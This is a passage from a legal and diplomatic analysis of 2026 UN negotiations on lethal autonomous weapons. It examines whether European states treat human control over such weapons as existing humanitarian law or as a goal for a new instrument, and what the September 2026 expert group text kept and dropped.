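Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee responsible for the issue, proposed a compromise on 23 October, under which states would negotiate for fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028 and complete a draft protocol by the end of that period. The review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

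*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night. On Friday afternoon the draft referred to negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then settled for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and later gave up the presumption. At about two in the morning the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the text contained neither.

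The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that they agreed to two more years of talks, used the softer verb "elaborate" and made no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half full or half empty. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC had called in 2023 for a finished treaty by 2026, a target that Austria adopted after Vienna.

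The new mandate goes a little further than the old one. From 2024 to 2026 the GGE could only formulate "elements of an instrument", whereas it is now supposed to produce the instrument. Governments can propose either a protocol or guidelines. But the phrase that Russia removed summarized the two-tier approach, so its removal that night set back the French and German proposal as well as the Austrian one. Both sets of prohibitions can return only if no party objects.

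Løvold concludes that states serious about these weapons will have to pursue rules elsewhere. In September Panama had suggested a different route through a special conference, which a majority of the parties can call under Article 8 of the Convention. The 70 parties that supported negotiations would be enough to call one, but adopting anything there would still require consensus unless the parties abandoned their usual practice. A treaty negotiated outside the Convention would avoid that problem, but it might not attract every state that wants binding rules. South Africa, for example, asked for a negotiating mandate in September but cautioned in the same speech against moving the talks to another forum.

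## Do European governments treat human control as existing law or as a goal for new law?

France, Germany and Austria treat human control as both existing law and a goal for new law. They hold that existing law already rules out weapons that operate outside human control, and they want a new instrument to settle how much control other autonomous weapons need. The British government holds instead that the law requires human judgement, and that control is how armed forces put that judgement into effect.

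### The argument from existing law

In their 2022 paper, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden made a short legal argument with three steps:

1. Autonomous weapons that cannot be used in accordance with international law, including IHL, are "de facto prohibited".
2. Weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command cannot be used in accordance with that law.
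3. These weapons are therefore "unlawful".

The seven states wrote down the first and third steps of the argument and joined them with "therefore". They left out the second step, which the argument needs.

The first step is hard to dispute, because anyone who uses a weapon that has no lawful use breaks the law. "De facto" is an odd term for a legal prohibition. The sponsors probably meant that no rule names these weapons, but the general rules have the same effect as a ban.

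The strongest argument for the second step is that IHL imposes its duties on people. If a weapon sets its own objectives, nobody has verified the target of its attack or weighed the civilian harm. The attack would breach the duty to take precautions even if it happened to hit only soldiers.

This reasoning is weaker for the rest of France's definition, which covers weapons that modify their mission framework without human validation. Suppose the loitering munition over the coast can extend its search ten kilometres out to sea, where the only radars belong to enemy warships. A commander who knew this could assess the whole area before launch, so the weapon would have at least one lawful use. The sponsors could reply that such a weapon is not "completely" outside human control. But on that reading the prohibition would cover almost no weapons, which was Moyes's objection to the 2021 papers.

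Even if all three steps hold, they apply only to a total absence of control and cannot show that a commander must be able to recall a munition or approve a change of target. The sponsors worded such conditions differently. States would "recognise" that weapons outside all control are unlawful, but "commit" to keeping appropriate control over the others. This suggests that the sponsors saw the first as existing law and the second as a new undertaking. The wording is not fully consistent, since states would also commit to "outlaw" the weapons that the sponsors had just called unlawful.

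The 2021 papers proposed only a commitment, and France's reason was that fully autonomous weapons could offer no lasting assurance of compliance with IHL. France also argued that year that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement. This is compatible with the 2022 argument, because even if IHL contains no separate duty of human control, people cannot perform its other duties if they have no part in the attack. France's 2021 reason may even be stronger, because it requires showing only that a commander who cannot be sure of a weapon's effects may not launch it, rather than proving that the weapon can never comply.

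France returned to this reason in a 2024 submission. It wrote that weapons without "any sustainable assurance" of compliance "are prohibited", and gave fully autonomous weapons as the example. Elsewhere it wrote that fully autonomous weapons "should be" and "must be" prohibited because they would conflict with the "key principle" of retaining human control. France did not specify whether this principle is a legal rule or a policy.

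France's 2024 submission also lists what humans must do, including approving substantial changes to a mission. But it requires all this only "to the extent required by international humanitarian law". The section on the role of humans therefore adds no duty to existing law, and any new obligations would have to come from the protocol that France proposed in the same document.

### Austria's case for developing the law

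Austria wrote in 2024 that the existing legal framework is "fully applicable" to autonomous weapons but "not sufficiently developed" to address all the challenges they raise. It also wrote that weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control "would violate" IHL. Both statements can be true because IHL forbids an attack whose effects nobody can limit, but does not specify how accurately, or over how many hours, a commander must be able to predict a system that learns.

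Two governments could therefore apply the same rule in good faith and reach different answers. Austria gave this as a reason for new law in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate wanted legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Some states also see a gap in accountability. The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters that these states want new rules because IHL places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, according to a report carried by ThePrint.

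Austria described the first of its two prohibitions, on weapons with unpredictable or uncontrollable effects, as following from IHL. It called the weapons covered by the second, which select people in a way that violates their dignity, "unacceptable" but did not claim that they violate IHL. The second prohibition borrows the words of the Martens clause, but Austria did not argue in this submission that the clause already makes these weapons unlawful. The natural reading is that the first prohibition would write down an existing rule and the second would create a new one.

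The ICRC, whose view of the law Austria shares, separates existing law from goals for new law more openly. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC found it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not pose a significant risk of violations. That risk is a good reason to make a rule, but it does not prove that existing law already contains one.

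The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. IHL may allow an attack on a civilian bus while it is carrying troops, but an autonomous weapon might strike the bus after the troops have left. The restriction would bar these weapons from attacking civilian buses at all, which IHL does not require of other weapons. The ICRC asked for such additions so that the text would not "merely restate" IHL.

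Austria treats meaningful human control partly as a way for states to achieve accountability, which it described as a "legal requirement". Its detailed conditions for control, such as limits on duration and area, are part of the future regulations it proposed. Austria wants a treaty that makes human control and these conditions binding on every state that joins.

### Control as a means of compliance

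Britain set out its view during the GGE's last session, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Its delegate began with Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions, which requires people to judge an attack's expected effects and anticipated military advantage. Armed forces then implement these judgements through "measures of control", which apply both to the weapon and to how and where they use it.

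On this view, a person does not have to exercise control at the moment of attack. A boundary written into a weapon's software could count as control, as long as a human had judged that attacks within it would be lawful. The British delegate called human mechanisms of control "only one facet" of the controls that compliance may require.

The argument is strongest for air defence. Singapore's delegate pointed out that incoming threats may arrive within seconds, which leaves nobody time to intervene meaningfully. A duty of continuous human control would rule out such a defence even if its operators had carefully chosen the place, time and type of target.

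The 2023 draft articles fit this position. Britain and Poland sponsored them with the United States and several other countries, and the title described them as prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of international humanitarian law". The two European sponsors were willing to list prohibited weapons but presented the list as a consequence of existing law.

In 2025, Britain also stayed out of the 42-state call for negotiations. France, Germany and twelve other NATO members joined the call, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Britain may have stayed out because it saw little need for new law, but it may have had other reasons.

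The weakness of this position is that it lets each government decide which measures it needs. In the same session, Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "can limit" could make essential safeguards optional. Canada, by contrast, said that the measures were not "existing or cumulative obligations". The ICRC considered all of them necessary, even if the details varied from case to case.

European governments are closer on the underlying law than their vocabulary suggests. The ICRC told the session that IHL requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. It did not consider this a new rule, since existing law requires users to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons. It said Switzerland, Ireland and France had made similar points that morning. Britain's emphasis on judging anticipated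 effects is compatible with this.

The harder disagreement is over what people must be able to do after launch. One proposal would have required humans to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this implied constant control. The ICRC agreed with New Zealand that a duty to determine whether an attack is lawful should also include acting on the answer.

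### What the GGE adopted in September 2026

The chair circulated a first draft of the group's report on 7 July. Its paragraph on human control listed a responsible chain of command, limits on the operation, an assurance that only a human could change the target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. On 1 September, a statement in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep these measures.

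During that week the chair replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". Britain and Israel supported the change. Israel said the old phrase could suggest ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

The chair explained further changes on 3 September, in another session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had deleted a paragraph that, in the December 2025 draft, said states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, but the chair thought "should" would risk "watering down existing obligations". He left the matter to possible future negotiations.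 Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

The group was still working on the text on the afternoon of Friday 4 September, when the chair proposed to "stop the clock" and reconvene at half past seven. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reports that the talks concluded that night. The text was not yet public when The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the agreement the next day. The December 2025 draft and delegates' descriptions from the week after the talks give a good idea of what the group adopted, but not the exact wording.

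The chair told the preparatory meeting that the elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the central point similarly. Italy added that humans may exercise this control "directly or indirectly", which is compatible with the British view. According to Norway, the report also lists some basic measures for keeping control.

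Several safeguards were dropped from the text. Norway regretted losing the requirement that a human authorise material changes to a weapon's mission. It was apparently still in the text on Friday afternoon, because Turkey's delegate commented then on a paragraph about human-authorised mission parameters. Ireland listed other losses, including predictability, reliability, traceability, ethical perspectives and legal reviews after modification.

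The group also dropped the ban on using weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited. The ICRC had said this ban reflected the existing prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Brazil complained that the final text "fell short of recognizing obligations derived from existing IHL". The deletion does not change those obligations, as Panama pointed out, because the elements are not binding.

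The central statement on control is therefore best read as a restatement of existing law, because it presents control and human judgement as something that compliance with that law requires. The measures are closer to proposals, and Germany called them "first possible measures for regulation". Neither the statement nor the measures were meant to make law. Portugal told the group on 3 September that it was "not codifying or developing new international law", and France reminded delegates that the text was not a treaty.

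### Does custom already require human control?

A customary rule needs both a general practice and acceptance of that practice as law. How well human control meets this test depends on what the rule would require.

If the rule is that attackers must be able to anticipate and limit the effects of their weapons, it has a strong basis in the established law on precautions and indiscriminate attacks. Governments do not need new customary law to apply it to a new technology.

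The evidence for a rule against weapons outside all human control is moderate. Seven European states called such weapons unlawful in 2022, and the 2026 consensus linked control to legal compliance. These statements are some evidence of *opinio juris*. But hours before the report's adoption, Turkey said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", according to a United Nations transcript. It added that accepting the paragraphs that use "must" did not mean acknowledging them as settled custom.

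One state's disclaimer cannot prevent a customary rule from forming, but together with the Portuguese and French remarks, it makes the September text weak evidence that states accepted a separate duty of control. State practice is also hard to interpret, since armies may avoid weapons outside all human control simply because they have no use for them.

The case that customary law requires states to keep specific forms of control, such as human approval of every material change to a mission, is weak. Canada denied that these measures were existing obligations, and the group removed the approval measure from its text. Norway, a sponsor of the 2022 paper, said in September 2026 that states still had to determine "where the limits of acceptable autonomy lie".

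European military practice could slightly strengthen the case that human control is existing law. The ICRC told the GGE that the measures in the draft "reflect existing military practice in the use of any weapon", including existing autonomous weapons. If so, European forces probably already limit the area and duration of attacks with autonomous weapons. But they have reasons besides legal obligation to do so, such as protecting their own troops and coordinating operations. Britain, the European government that described these measures most fully, treated them as ways of carrying out legal judgements. Practice may also be changing, since Ireland said that armies increasingly use autonomous weapons on the battlefield.

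A call for a new prohibition is not by itself evidence that no rule exists. The Convention's amended protocol on mines, for example, repeats the old rule against indiscriminate use and adds technical standards for self-destruction. A call for a ban would be evidence if a government argued that the ban was necessary because the law now permits the weapon, but the sponsors of the 2022 paper argued that the law does not permit it. Ziegler reports that states failed in November 2026 to agree on a mandate for a binding ban. That failure is also poor evidence that the law permits weapons outside human control, because Russia and the United States opposed new binding rules by arguing that existing law is sufficient.

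The Vienna summary called on states to "explicitly" prohibit two kinds of weapon. The first kind cannot be used in accordance with international law, and "explicitly" implies that a prohibition already exists but has not been written down for autonomous weapons. The second kind is only "ethically unacceptable", so a prohibition would be new. Writing down the first prohibition could still add something, because IHL mainly governs the use of weapons, whereas a treaty could also ban their manufacture and transfer. The paragraph that the chair deleted on 3 September dealt with this.
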